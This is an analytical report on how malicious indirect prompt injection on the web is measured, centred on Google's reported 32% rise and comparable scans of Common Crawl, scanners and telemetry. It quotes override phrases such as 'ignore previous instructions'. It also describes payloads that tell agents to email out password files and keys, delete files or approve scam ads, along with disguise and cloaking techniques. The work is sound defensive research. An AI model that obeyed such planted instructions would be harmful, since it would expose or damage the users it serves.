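# Measuring the growth of malicious prompt injection in the wild

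## What prompt injection is, and the scan that reported a 32% rise

Prompt injection is text written to make an AI system follow the writer's instructions instead of those of the system's user or operator. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that take in text (the prompt) and produce text in reply. Some are AI agents, which can also browse the web, send messages or run commands on a user's behalf. Because these systems now read web pages for people, anyone who can publish a web page can try to give them instructions. In April 2026, Google reported that malicious prompt injection in a public archive of the web had grown by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, and news outlets in several languages repeated the figure.

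In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected instructions. For example, someone might tell a shop's customer-service bot to ignore the shop's rules and write his homework. This involves only the user and the operator who set the rules. In indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in content that the system reads while working, such as a web page, an email or a document. The user has usually never seen them and is often the victim.

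Google found a harmless example of prompt injection on a live website. The screenshot in @IT's *Googleが20億のWebを分析 AIを狙う「間接的プロンプトインジェクション」の実態* (2026) shows a line in the page's source code, invisible to human visitors, that instructs AI assistants to behave like a little bird. A person who asks an assistant to summarise that page may get the summary in chirps, which neither that person nor the company behind the assistant wanted. The instruction came from the website's author, who had no authority to give it.

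### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Before a model responds, the software around it joins the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the system has fetched, such as the page with the bird. The model receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of words in which it processes language. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, stresses that nothing inside this sequence marks one stretch as the developer's orders. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, write more cautiously that applications have no reliable mechanism for preserving the boundary between instructions and data. The cautious wording is better because developers do label the parts and train models to give the operator's words more weight than a stranger's. But the labels are only more tokens, and the training makes this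 behavior more likely without guaranteeing it.

Training a model to ignore every instruction in the material it reads wouldn't help either. A user who asks an agent to set up a program using an online guide wants it to follow the guide's steps, which are also instructions from a stranger. Those steps differ from an injection because they serve the user's purpose, but that isn't always clear from the wording.

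Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* lists the successive defences in its Gemini assistant: classifiers that scan incoming pages and emails, checks within the model, and fixed rules outside the model that limit which links it may open. The fixed rules are there because no detector catches every attempt.

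The indirect attack entered the research literature in February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues published *Not what you've signed up for*. They pointed out that everyone had so far assumed the attacker was the person typing. They also demonstrated attacks on working products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat, which they could influence with text that a human reader of the page would not see. Many laboratory studies followed, but evidence from live websites consisted mostly of scattered reports, and Khodayari and colleagues still called it anecdotal in April 2026. Nobody knew how common planted instructions were or what the people planting them wanted. Khodayari and colleagues' scan of 1.2 billion web addresses appeared that month, as did Google's scan.

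### From planting to harm, and from stock to flow

A harmful indirect injection requires four steps: someone plants the text, an AI system reads it, the system follows the instructions in it, and someone is harmed as a result. Greshake and colleagues described much the same sequence in 2023, in which a planted instruction is retrieved and leads to an unwanted action or a misled user.

An injection can fail at any step. An AI system may never visit the page, or the software that prepares the page for the model may strip out the hidden text. The model may read the injection and carry on with the user's task. If it does obey, it may lack the means to do damage. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) includes this last point from Forcepoint, a security company that published its own findings in the same week as Google. Forcepoint said that a browser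 assistant that can only summarise is a low risk, while an agent that can send emails, run commands or make payments is an attractive target. The bird prank can be planted, read and obeyed and still produce nothing worse than a silly summary, and an order to wipe a disk has no effect if no agent opens the page.

A scan of web pages can detect only the planting step of an attack, not the later ones. Security researchers describe what they find this way as "in the wild", meaning it is on a live system rather than in a laboratory or a demonstration. The phrase doesn't imply that the attack worked.

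Even planting allows two different counts. The stock is the number of injections present at one time. The flow is the number that people add over a period. The two are connected by simple bookkeeping:

later stock = earlier stock + additions − removals

Suppose, with invented figures, that an archive held 100 malicious injections in November and 132 in February. People may have added 32 while none disappeared, or they may have added 80 while 48 disappeared because sites closed or their owners cleaned them up. The total rises by 32% in both cases, but in the second people planted injections two and a half times as fast.

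The total number of injections can rise even while people plant fewer new ones. If people had added 60 injections in the three months before November and only 32 in the three months after it, planting would have fallen by almost half while the total kept growing. Web pages can stay up for years, so each new scan can count old injections again. We can't use two totals to tell whether attackers are becoming more active, because we would also need to know when each injection first appeared.

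### Google's scan

Google published its post on 23 April 2026. According to Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026), Thomas Brunner, Yu-Han Liu and Moni Pande signed it, and the work was a collaboration between the Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks attackers, and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They wanted to know whether and why real attackers were using a technique that researchers had discussed for years.

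Google looked at the public web because it is the easiest of the possible channels to observe. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that releases monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion web pages each. Google said it chose the archive for ease of access and reproducibility, and noted that it conveniently supplies each page's plain text alongside the source code. The pages are mostly static, come from what Google called the English-speaking web, and include blogs, forums and comments. Most social media is missing because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or disallow crawlers.

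The main difficulty was that people write about prompt injection far more than they commit it. A search for the typical phrases turns up research papers, educational blog posts and security articles that quote injections in order to explain them, and the team found that such pages made up the majority of its raw detections. It therefore passed the pages through three filters, from coarse to fine:

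1. A phrase search picked out candidate pages. The team looked for popular wordings, such as a demand to ignore earlier instructions or a clause beginning "if you are an AI".
2. Gemini classified the candidates. It had to judge the intent of the suspicious text and whether that text belonged to the document around it or looked out of place there.
3. People reviewed the classified results by hand.

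A security article that quotes an injection matches the phrase search, but the classification step should remove it because the quotation fits its surroundings. An instruction to an AI in the middle of a recipe should pass that step. The team acknowledged that the method is not exhaustive and may miss injections with uncommon wording. If the phrase search misses an injection, the later filters never check it.

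Most of what remained fell into six groups. Many were pranks similar to the bird example. The team used "helpful guidance" for injections by website authors who want AI summaries of their pages to include extra context, such as a reminder that readers should check the facts for themselves. Google considered this benign but noted that it could easily become malicious, since the same technique could add misinformation or send readers to another site. Injections for search promotion try to get AI assistants to recommend one business over its competitors. Some were simple, and at least one was an elaborate text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

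Other website owners want to keep AI agents away. Many just ask them not to crawl the site. One tried to lure them to a separate page that never stops loading text, presumably to waste their computing resources or make them time out.

Google called the remaining two groups, exfiltration and destruction, "malicious". Exfiltration is data theft, and the team saw only a few attempts. Its example was an instruction for the assistant to email out the machine's network address, its password file and the contents of the folder that holds login keys. The team took this for a website author's experiment. Destructive injections are meant to vandalise the user's computer. The example would attempt to delete all the user's files if an agent ran it, but the team thought it unlikely to succeed.

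Help Net Security's coverage also counted injections meant to manipulate search or repel AI agents as malicious, which would make the category much wider. The headings of Google's post suggest that the 32% covers only exfiltration and destruction, though Google never explicitly defined the category. Another example that circulated at the time, a page with complete instructions for an agent to make a PayPal payment, came from Forcepoint's research, not Google's scan.

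The team judged the injections in both malicious groups to be unsophisticated. Security researchers had published working exfiltration methods in 2025, but the scan found no significant number of injections that used them. Google concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale, and that the injections it found came mostly from individual website authors who were experimenting or playing pranks.

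Google's team ran the same scan on several versions of the archive. In one sentence near the end, the post reports that the malicious category grew by 32% in relative terms from November 2025 to February 2026, meaning that the later value was 1.32 times the earlier one. Google read this as a sign of growing interest in the attack. That reading concerns the flow, or what people are newly doing, but the scans as Google described them measure a stock.

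Google also expected attempts to grow in scale and sophistication in the near future, for reasons independent of the 32% rise. Attackers weigh the effort of an attack against the likely gain. Prompt injection used to be exotic, and even a compromised AI system often could not carry out the malicious action reliably. Today's systems are more capable, which makes them more valuable to subvert, and attackers have started using AI agents to automate their work, which reduces the effort. Infobae acknowledged that three months do not make a historical series and relied on this argument about incentives instead. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast that the scan does not confirm.

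### What Google did not publish

For a figure that has travelled so far, the 32% came with very little attached. Google did not give:

- The number of malicious cases at either date. A rise from 25 to 33 is a rise of 32%, and so is a rise from 2,500 to 3,300.
- The number of pages scanned. A snapshot of 3 billion pages is half as large again as one of 2 billion, a bigger difference than the growth in question, and Google did not explain whether it searched whole snapshots or adjusted its counts for their size.
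- The number of snapshots compared. A monthly archive offers up to four from November to February, and the values in between would show whether the category climbed steadily or jumped once.
- The unit counted. It could be injections, pages or whole websites. If one owner puts the same line on a thousand pages, the count goes up by a thousand or by one.
- Any margin of error.

Google also did not report growth in the other categories, so readers cannot tell whether malicious injections grew faster than pranks and search promotion or only kept pace with them. Nor did it publish its full list of phrases or the instructions it gave to Gemini. Google chose Common Crawl for reproducibility, but without these details outsiders cannot repeat the scan, even though they can download the same archive. The 32% figure may well be right, but for now readers cannot check it.

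Google's later publications have done little to fill the gaps. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), a recurring report on how attackers use and target AI, contains no new count of injections on the web. It mentions prompt injection in passing, for example as one way to steal credentials through carelessly built add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw. The September edition included a more relevant case. According to SecurityBrief Asia, Google had tracked a criminal group, TeamPCP, that compromised widely used collections of open-source software. The group's techniques included prompt injection meant to influence how AI coding assistants and security scanners judged the malicious code. Unlike most of the specimens from the April scan, these injections had a known criminal author and a practical purpose. They also targeted the tools programmers use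 to write and check software, which a search of ordinary web pages would hardly cover.

In April Google announced a separate study of social media, which Common Crawl barely covers and where people have already observed prompt injections. Google does not appear to have published that study.

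## Where injections can be observed, and what each source misses

Each study counts injections within a sampling frame, the set of pages or messages it could have examined, and gives no direct evidence about anything outside it. No frame covers every place where an AI system might pick up an injection. Public archives hold web pages but not inboxes, and a security company's records cover mainly what its own crawlers and customers encounter.

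### Common Crawl

Common Crawl, the archive that Google scanned, is a sample of the web. Its crawler, CCBot, works from a long list of addresses each month. According to Khodayari and colleagues, these come from earlier crawls, feeds that announce new articles, and sitemaps, which are files listing a website's pages. In 2018 Common Crawl said the crawler also started at the home pages of the top 40 million hosts (individual website names) or domains and followed links up to four steps away. The archive is unlikely to include a page that no other page links to and no sitemap lists.

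Site owners can also keep Common Crawl's crawler out. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) explains that a website can publish a file called robots.txt telling particular crawlers which pages they may not visit, but that obeying it is voluntary. Common Crawl obeys, but Khodayari and colleagues point out that AI agents do not consistently do so, so an agent may read pages that the archive leaves out. Those pages could contain unusually many injections, because an owner who bans crawlers may also write instructions to deter AI systems.

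Common Crawl warns that popular domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive, because its crawler respects bans and tries not to overload servers. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on less popular ones. The share of pages with an injection may therefore be higher in the archive than among the pages people actually visit.

Login walls keep most social media out of Common Crawl. Of the 12,075 injections that Khodayari and colleagues found in the archive, only 220 (1.8%) came from users, for example in comments. We can't infer from this how often people post injections in comments, because the archive lacks the platforms where people write most comments. Paywalls are less of a barrier. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* reports an investigation by The Atlantic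 that found millions of paywalled articles in the archive. Some paywalls cover the text only after the page has loaded, so a program that saves the page as it arrives still captures the text.

Common Crawl's statistics don't fit Google's description of the archive as the English-speaking web. Common Crawl runs a detector that can recognise 160 languages, and its counts of character encodings (the schemes computers use to store letters) show large holdings in other scripts. One crawl from 2018 included 54.7 million pages in an older Cyrillic encoding and about 26 million in two Japanese ones. Google's description may fit its search better than the archive, since the search phrases it gave as examples are in English. The mix of languages may also change, as Skrenta (2026) wrote in *Q2 2026 Update* that Common Crawl is working to improve its coverage of overlooked languages. If the English share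 falls, a search for English phrases will find fewer injections even if none have been removed from the web.

Each crawl comes in several versions. For November 2025, the full server responses take up 82.55 TiB compressed and the extracted plain text 6.70 TiB. The plain text is much quicker to search, but it leaves out HTTP headers, which are lines a server sends before the page itself, and comments in the source code. About 70% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues collected were in headers, comments and other places that browsers don't display. Google did not say which version it searched.

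### How the archive changes from month to month

Google compared crawls from different months, but the set of pages crawled changes from month to month. The figures below come from *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Çelikkanat, Ostendorff and Stewart, 2025), *November 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2025), *December 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Vaughan and Nagel, 2025) and *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Foppiano, Vaughan and Dalhuijsen, 2026). The January page count comes from Purdue RCAC (2026), a university computing centre that keeps a copy of the archive.

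| Crawl | Pages | Hosts | Addresses never crawled before | New addresses as a share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.61 billion | 47 million | 747 million | 29% |
| November 2025 | 2.29 billion | 45.2 million | 636 million | 28% |
| December 2025 | 2.16 billion | 46 million | 783 million | 36% |
| January 2026 | 2.30 billion | – | – | – |
| February 2026 | 2.1 billion | 45.5 million | 626 million | 30% |

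The February crawl had about 8% fewer pages than November's and almost the same number of hosts. So a bigger archive can't explain Google's 32% rise, though a different selection of pages still could.

Common Crawl measures how far two crawls overlap by their Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = addresses in both crawls ÷ addresses in either crawl

It publishes the results as charts, but the release notes are enough to work out an upper limit on the similarity between November's and February's crawls. The 626 million addresses that were new in February can't have been in November's crawl. If every page has its own address, at most 2.1 − 0.626 = 1.47 billion addresses were in both. The two crawls together contain at least 2.29 + 2.1 − 1.47 = 2.92 billion addresses, so the similarity is at most 1.47 ÷ 2.92, or about 0.5. The true value is lower unless November's crawl included all the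 remaining addresses in February's.

Pages that stay exactly the same are rarer still. Common Crawl notes that the overlap in content is about the same size as the 1% error in its estimates. It compares digests, short codes computed from a page's contents, so even a new date at the top of a page makes it count as different.

The turnover matters because injections cluster on certain hosts. In Khodayari and colleagues' data, two hosts carried 1,463 injections with the same wording, nearly a tenth of the collection. If the crawler takes more pages from such a host one month than the next, the count changes even though nobody has planted or removed an injection.

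Common Crawl's own rules and mistakes can have the same effect. Common Crawl reports that a configuration error left some country-code domains out of certain crawls between September 2022 and October 2023. It also cuts off large files, at 1 MiB until March 2025 and at 5 MiB since. Both ends of Google's comparison fall under the newer limit, but a study that started in 2024 might find more injections in later crawls only because they preserve more of each long page. Common Crawl's *July 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 40.5 million hosts, 14% fewer than in October 2025.

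That July, Common Crawl also deliberately changed its list of addresses, adding several million possible locations of llms.txt, a file in which a website can describe itself to language models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) covers the 584,107 non-empty files that the crawl retrieved. Ten seemed to contain classic prompt injections, and four of those were genuine. One asked the reader to become a catgirl, and another was a security researcher's clearly labelled test. Four cases would hardly affect a trend, but the experiment added a class of text written for AI systems that earlier crawls had barely covered. The analysis warns that a single crawl can't show growth and that the hosts Common Crawl can fetch are "not the same thing as the web".

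The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of individual pages, so researchers can follow the same pages over time. Khodayari and colleagues used it to look up earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages on which they had found injections in October 2025. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection, as did 77% of those with a copy from six months earlier and 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier. The method guarantees a rise like this whether or not injections are becoming more common, because the team started from pages that had an injection in October and so missed any whose injections had disappeared before then. To measure growth this way, researchers would have to choose the pages without knowing which of them contained injections.

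### Censys and Shodan

A crawler that follows links can't find a server that nothing links to. Khodayari and colleagues therefore added Censys and Shodan, commercial search services that find servers by contacting IP addresses and recording the responses. The results looked very different from those in Common Crawl.

The team found 12,075 injections on 285 hosts in Common Crawl, or about 42 per host. It found 2,771 on 1,700 hosts in Censys, fewer than two per host, and 541 on 155 hosts in Shodan. The scanners' results suggest that well over a thousand websites each have one or two injections. Someone who looked only at Common Crawl would instead conclude that a few hundred websites plant injections in bulk.

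Much of this difference comes from HTTP headers. By subtraction, about three quarters of the injections from the scanners were in headers, compared with 45% of those from Common Crawl. One wording, an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appeared on 1,018 hosts. Only 285 hosts in the Common Crawl sample had any injection, so at least 733 of the 1,018 must have come from the scanners. A single operator or shared server software could have put this wording on many hosts, so the 1,018 hosts may reflect far fewer decisions to plant an injection.

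The scanners also miss pages. The Censys results covered only about 1.1 pages per host, so we can learn little from them about pages deeper inside a website. Many websites can also share one IP address, and a scanner that connects without specifying a site's name may receive only a default page. Khodayari and colleagues searched both services for suspicious phrases and received the matching records, but had no comparable total to divide by, so they estimated prevalence from Common Crawl alone.

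### Security companies and commercial indexes

Security companies collect telemetry, which is records from their own crawlers and their customers' products. In March 2026 Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, published *Fooling AI Agents*, a report on the injections in its telemetry. Its main case was a scam page that advertised "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 injection attempts telling AI ad reviewers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on an AI ad reviewer in actual use.

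Some of these injections were decoded by a script and inserted after the page had loaded, with a delay so that a security scan might finish first. Common Crawl stores such scripts but does not run them, so a search of its archive for readable phrases would miss these injections. A tool that loads pages as a browser does and waits long enough can catch them.

Unit 42 reported percentages without saying how many pages it examined, how many injections it found, or which products supplied the records. Some of the percentages also conflict. Attempts to get past content moderation make up 9.5% of cases in the report's text but 5.5% in the description of its chart. Even with better documentation, a trend in telemetry would be hard to interpret, because detections can rise when a company gains customers or improves its software.

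Commercial web indexes raise similar problems. *Hidden prompts in HTML*, from the web-data company Dataprovider.com, reports that the number of hostnames with the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" was stable until June 2024, jumped in July and kept growing through 2025. The series is much longer than Google's, and the index covers source code and scripts as well as visible text. But the report gives no figures for the trend, and a search for one phrase also finds pages that merely discuss injections. The company links the jump partly to the mainstream adoption of AI browsers, but the two it names, ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity Comet, came out only in 2025, after the jump.

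### Links and emails

An injection can be in a link instead of a web page. Unit 42 mentions a method in which the attacker adds instructions to the end of a legitimate web address, after a # sign. Browsers don't send that part of the address to the website, so the injection appears only where someone shares the link, and a crawler that fetches the page records nothing unusual.

Finding such links, or injections in emails, requires records of what people send and open. Microsoft used logs of links and emails for its February 2026 report on "AI recommendation poisoning", which means planting instructions to bias what an AI assistant recommends. Such logs measure actual exposure more closely than a web archive, because an email has at least one recipient, while an archived page may have no readers. But they cover only the company's own users, and the company can't publish the messages for others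 to check without violating those users' privacy. A mass mailing can also inflate the count by putting the same instruction into thousands of inboxes.

### Cloaking

A website can send different versions of the same page to different visitors, a practice known as cloaking. It can choose the version based on the name that a visiting program normally announces, such as GPTBot for one of OpenAI's crawlers, or on the visitor's IP address or behaviour. An AI agent can then receive the injection while everyone else gets a clean page.

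Common Crawl's crawler is easy to recognise, so a website that hides its injection from crawlers would show CCBot a clean page, and Common Crawl would store that page. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not detect this kind of cloaking, and searching more of the archive would not have helped. In January 2026 they revisited the pages they had found, and in 1,583 cases the injection no longer appeared. The owner might have removed it, or the website might have recognised the automated browser and left it out. The team reloaded pages in an ordinary browser window and checked them by hand.

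Researchers can look for cloaking by requesting a page under several identities and comparing the responses. This works only if one of those identities is one the website targets. If an attacker targets a single company's agent, and that agent browses from the company's own IP addresses, the attack would be very hard for outsiders to detect.

Cloaking weakens Google's conclusion that attackers are still unsophisticated. Criminals have a much stronger reason than pranksters to hide injections from crawlers, because security companies use crawlers to find and block malicious pages. An archive of openly served pages will therefore overrepresent amateurs, though none of these studies measured by how much. If cloaking became common, the number of injections in Common Crawl could even fall while attacks increased.

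### Why two studies disagree about visibility

Unit 42 classed 37.8% of its cases as visible plain text. Khodayari and colleagues found that 236 of 15,387 injections, or 1.5%, were visible when a browser displayed the page. Both figures could be correct, because the studies differ in what they included and how they defined "visible".

The 15,387 injections include 10,779 in headers, comments and other places that browsers don't display. Headers account for 7,887 of these, but Unit 42's list of delivery methods doesn't mention them. The other 4,608 injections are in ordinary page elements. By January 2026, 1,583 of those had vanished and another 86 were on pages that would not load, which left 2,939 to examine. Counting hosts instead of injections further raises the share that is visible, since some websites repeat one hidden text on many pages.

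| Basis, from the data of Khodayari and colleagues | Visible | Total | Share visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All injections | 236 | 15,387 | 1.5% |
| Injections in ordinary page elements | 236 | 4,608 | 5.1% |
| Injections in ordinary page elements, still present in January 2026 | 236 | 2,939 | 8.0% |
| Hosts with injections of that kind | 34 | 139 to 173 | 20% to 24% |

The total number of hosts is a range because one host can carry both visible and hidden injections. The same data therefore support any figure from 1.5% to over 20%. The missing injections alone could not account for this difference, because even if all 1,669 had been visible, visible injections would make up only 12% of all injections.

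The two studies also define hidden text differently. Khodayari and colleagues loaded each page, measured the text, and counted it as hidden if, for example, its contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1 or it lay outside the visible part of the window. That contrast limit comes from accessibility guidelines, and most people can read plenty of pale grey text that fails it. Unit 42 sorted injections by delivery method and used "visible plaintext" for sentences in page footers, which few visitors read. Footers are often below the first screenful, so the same sentences might count as hidden under the first study's test.

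The two frames also capture injections by different people. Many of those in the academic study are anti-crawler notices that website operators placed in headers. Unit 42 looked for attacks by malicious websites. Scammers may prefer plain text because it reaches any AI system that reads the page, including those that don't pass headers to the model. Nobody outside Palo Alto Networks can tell how much each explanation contributes, because the company published neither its total nor the unit it counted.

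Khodayari and colleagues suggest that invisibility could be used to detect injections, but a filter that relied on it would miss more than a third of Unit 42's cases.

### Which measurements outsiders can repeat

The public archives are the only sources here that let outsiders repeat a measurement on the same material. The money and time required depend on the question. Common Crawl located its llms.txt files through an index of web addresses for about $0.30. Khodayari and colleagues needed about four weeks and 50 parallel workers to collect roughly half of one crawl with its full contents. At that pace, collecting both the November and February crawls in full would take about 15 weeks.

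| Source | Coverage | Main blind spots | Can outsiders repeat the measurement over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 2 to 3 billion public pages a month | Sites with logins or crawler bans, text assembled by scripts, cloaked pages, links and emails | Yes, but the selection of pages changes every month |
| Internet Archive | Dated copies of individual pages | Pages without a copy near the chosen date, cloaked pages | Yes, on the same pages where copies exist |
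| Censys and Shodan | Servers that answer at numeric addresses, whether or not anything links to them | Pages deeper inside a site, websites that share an address, no total for calculating a rate | Partly, through the companies' search services |
| Dataprovider.com's index | Source code, scripts and visible text of crawled websites | Other wordings than the one phrase, no published figures for the trend | No, not from the published account |
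| Unit 42's telemetry | Pages in Palo Alto Networks' records, including some injections that scripts assemble | Anything its crawlers and customers don't encounter, no published totals | No |
| Microsoft's logs | Links and emails in the company's own records | Other companies' users, injections on pages that nobody links to or sends | No |

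## How injections are found among billions of pages

Injections are very rare. Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 crawl, 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or eight in every million. Nobody can read a billion pages, so a scan has to start with an automatic search that takes little compute, then examine only the results closely. Google's three filters worked the same way, but Khodayari and colleagues published far more about each step.

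A language model could in principle read every page, but this would be expensive. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity and two universities, found that checking web pages for injections with leading models costs $19 to $181 per thousand pages. At those rates, checking 1.2 billion pages would cost $23 million to $217 million. The team's own small detector costs $0.18 per thousand pages, or about $216,000 for the whole collection.

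False alarms are the bigger problem with the lightweight detector. In its best test, it wrongly flagged 1.35% of clean pages. On 1.2 billion pages, that would mean 16 million false alarms, against roughly 10,000 pages with a confirmed injection. For even half of its alarms to be real, a detector would have to flag fewer than one clean page in 124,000. The detector may do better on ordinary pages, since the clean pages in the benchmark are copies of pages that once had an injection, but its false alarm rate would have to be more than a thousand times lower.

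### Searching for thousands of phrases in one pass

Khodayari and colleagues began with a list of indicators, which are phrases to search for. They collected wordings from research papers, industry reports and public demonstrations, and looked for recurring patterns, such as telling a model to drop its instructions, take on a new role or reveal hidden text. Then they created variations by swapping in other verbs and nouns. For example, "ignore previous instructions" led to "ignore all previous instructions" and to versions with "commands" in place of "instructions". The final list had 3,963 phrases. It had to be this long because the search matches exact wording, so one unexpected word in the middle of a phrase breaks the match.

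The team searched about 200 TiB of data for 3,963 phrases using the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds all the phrases in a single pass. Searching for each phrase separately would have taken 3,963 passes. The algorithm arranges the phrases in a tree, where phrases with the same beginning share a branch, then reads the text one character at a time and follows the matching branch.

When a match fails halfway, the program continues without rereading any text. Suppose the list contains "ignore previous instructions" and "previous commands", and the text reads "ignore previous commands". The program follows the first phrase until it reaches the "c" of "commands", which doesn't fit. The tree contains a shortcut from "ignore previous" to the "previous" that begins the second phrase, so the program jumps there and completes the match. The search time therefore depends on the length of the text and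 the number of matches, and hardly at all on how many phrases are on the list.

### From matches to confirmed injections

The search of Common Crawl returned 27,860 matches, and Censys and Shodan added another 3,346.

| Source | Matches | Confirmed injections | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |
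| All three | 31,206 | 15,387 | 49% |

The last column shows the precision of the phrase search before review, meaning the share of its matches that were real injections. Fewer than half of the matches in Common Crawl were real.

To sort the matches, Khodayari and colleagues extracted 1,000 characters of context around each one and recorded its position, for example in a paragraph, a comment or a title. They grouped matches that had the same phrase, context and position so that a reviewer could judge each group at once. From a random sample of 1,000 groups, they identified recurring harmless cases, mainly tutorials, documentation and code examples. They then automatically applied the label of each case in the sample to other matches with the same surrounding markup, URL parameters and page topic.

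Two reviewers then worked through the rest. They opened representative pages in a browser, gave priority to text that was hidden or addressed language models directly, and read the remaining cases one by one. They counted a match if it functioned as an instruction to an AI system, and rejected it if the page only quoted, described or explained such an instruction. They couldn't decide this from the text's position alone. For example, the final collection includes 318 injections in JavaScript comments, where harmless matches also recurred.

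Each reviewer handled a separate part of the material, and the team cross-checked 200 random entries from each part. The team resolved disagreements by discussion but didn't report how many there were, so we can't tell how often a second reviewer would have changed the first one's decision. The automatic labeling could also have missed injections. If an injection on a technology blog had the same markup as the tutorials around it, it could have inherited their harmless label.

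The team accepted every match in HTTP headers without review, on the grounds that such phrases have no place in standard headers. The rule seems sound, because the injections were in non-standard fields with names such as "X-AI" and "X-LLM", and headers don't contain tutorials that could match by mistake. But it raises the precision. Without the 5,408 header injections in Common Crawl, about 6,700 of the remaining 22,500 matches were real, or 30%. A scan of the extracted plain text, which has no headers, would have a precision closer to this figure. Precision by host is also low, since only 285 of the 999 hosts with a match had a confirmed injection.

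### Articles about injections match the same phrases

As in Google's scan, many of the rejected matches came from people explaining prompt injection. Forcepoint had the same problem when it searched for only four phrases, including "ignore previous instructions" and "if you are an LLM". Sewani writes in the company's April report, *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, that an analyst has to check whether the page hides the text and whether the text addresses an AI system or is cited as an example, and that this analysis doesn't scale easily.

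Some pages both quote injections and give instructions to AI agents. Unit 42's report on injections quotes many of them, and it opens with a directive for AI agents to treat the page as educational and not to follow the commands or links in it. The quoted injections are clearly examples, but the directive is a real instruction from the page's author, and it might lead an agent to decline when a user asks it to check those links. Two careful reviewers could therefore classify the page differently.

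Publicity can therefore raise the number of raw detections without any new attacks. Reviewers rejected 15,785 matches in Common Crawl as harmless. If there had been twice as many of these harmless pages, the search would have returned 43,645 matches, 57% more, but the same 12,075 injections. Review removes most of this effect, but if reviewers mistakenly accepted 2% of the harmless matches, the extra pages would still add about 300 false injections to the final count. Interest in prompt injection grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, so any comparison over that period depends on the accuracy of the filters applied after the search.

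### From detections to the true number

Precision covers only one kind of error. The other measure is recall, the share of real injections that the search finds. Together they connect the number of detections to the number of injections that exist:

true number = detections × precision ÷ recall

Detections multiplied by precision gives the real injections found. Dividing by recall then adds the ones the search missed.

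In a hypothetical search, reviewers confirm 600 of 1,500 matches as injections, so precision is 40%. If recall is 30%, the archive contains 1,500 × 0.4 ÷ 0.3 = 2,000 injections. If recall is 60%, it contains 1,000, even though the matches and the reviewers' work are the same.

Researchers can measure precision by checking what they found, but they can't measure recall this way because the missed injections are scattered among a billion pages that nobody has looked at. So Khodayari and colleagues call their result a lower bound. The part of Common Crawl they searched contained about 24,000 injections if their recall was 50%, and about 120,000 if it was 10%. Their data don't support one figure over the other. If recall improves between two scans, the measured growth will be too high.

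### What a phrase search misses

Khodayari and colleagues list the main gaps in their method as injections in languages other than English, disguised text, instructions inside images, and wordings that no one had documented. One attacker can use many disguises, as on the scam page meant to deceive AI ad reviewers. According to Unit 42, the attacker put invisible characters between letters, replaced Latin letters with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, split a command across several page elements, reversed the order of characters, and encoded text in several ways, in one case twice over. Other copies of the command were in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew, and a script drew one as an image. An exact search for English phrases would miss all of these, but it might still find the page because the attacker also included simpler copies. Such disguises therefore distort a count of injections more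 than a count of pages.

Attackers can also escape the search without disguising their text if they avoid stock phrases. One site in Unit 42's report imitated a well-known betting platform, and a sentence in its footer recommended the site as the only trusted source. A sentence like that doesn't need to mention earlier instructions.

In Chen and colleagues' collection, 24.4% of the injections shared no language with the page around them. The most common case was an English injection on a page in another language. Searching for English phrases can find these, as long as the scan includes pages in other languages.

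The same collection gives some idea of how much the results depend on the search method. Chen and colleagues started with pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. A page became a candidate if a language-model classifier flagged it or if it was in a daily sample of pages that matched one of 25 text patterns. This broader search brought in far more harmless pages. Three language models then judged each of the 1,092,957 distinct candidates twice, and only 58,036 (5.3%) received at least four of the six votes.

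The attacks in the finished benchmark look quite different from those in the phrase-based study. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of their injections tried to override the model's earlier instructions, but a team that searches for override phrases will naturally find that nearly all injections are overrides. In the benchmark, only 4,180 of 38,675 attacks (11%) are classified as "ignore previous instructions". More common types change the model's role, lead it through several stages, or tempt it with tools it supposedly has. The search method explains only part of the contrast. Each attack in the benchmark has just one type, so an attack classified as changing the model's role may also contain an override phrase. The browser agent also read emails and shared documents, which Common Crawl lacks, and about a sixth of the attacks come from an older benchmark.

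Like cloaking, this weakens Google's conclusion about unsophisticated attackers. Google searched for popular wordings, and people who copy their injections are the most likely to use one. Suppose that half of the 2,000 injections in the invented archive above are crude and half are carefully disguised, and that the search finds 550 of the crude ones and 50 of the disguised ones. Then 92% of the injections it finds are crude, although only half of all the injections are.

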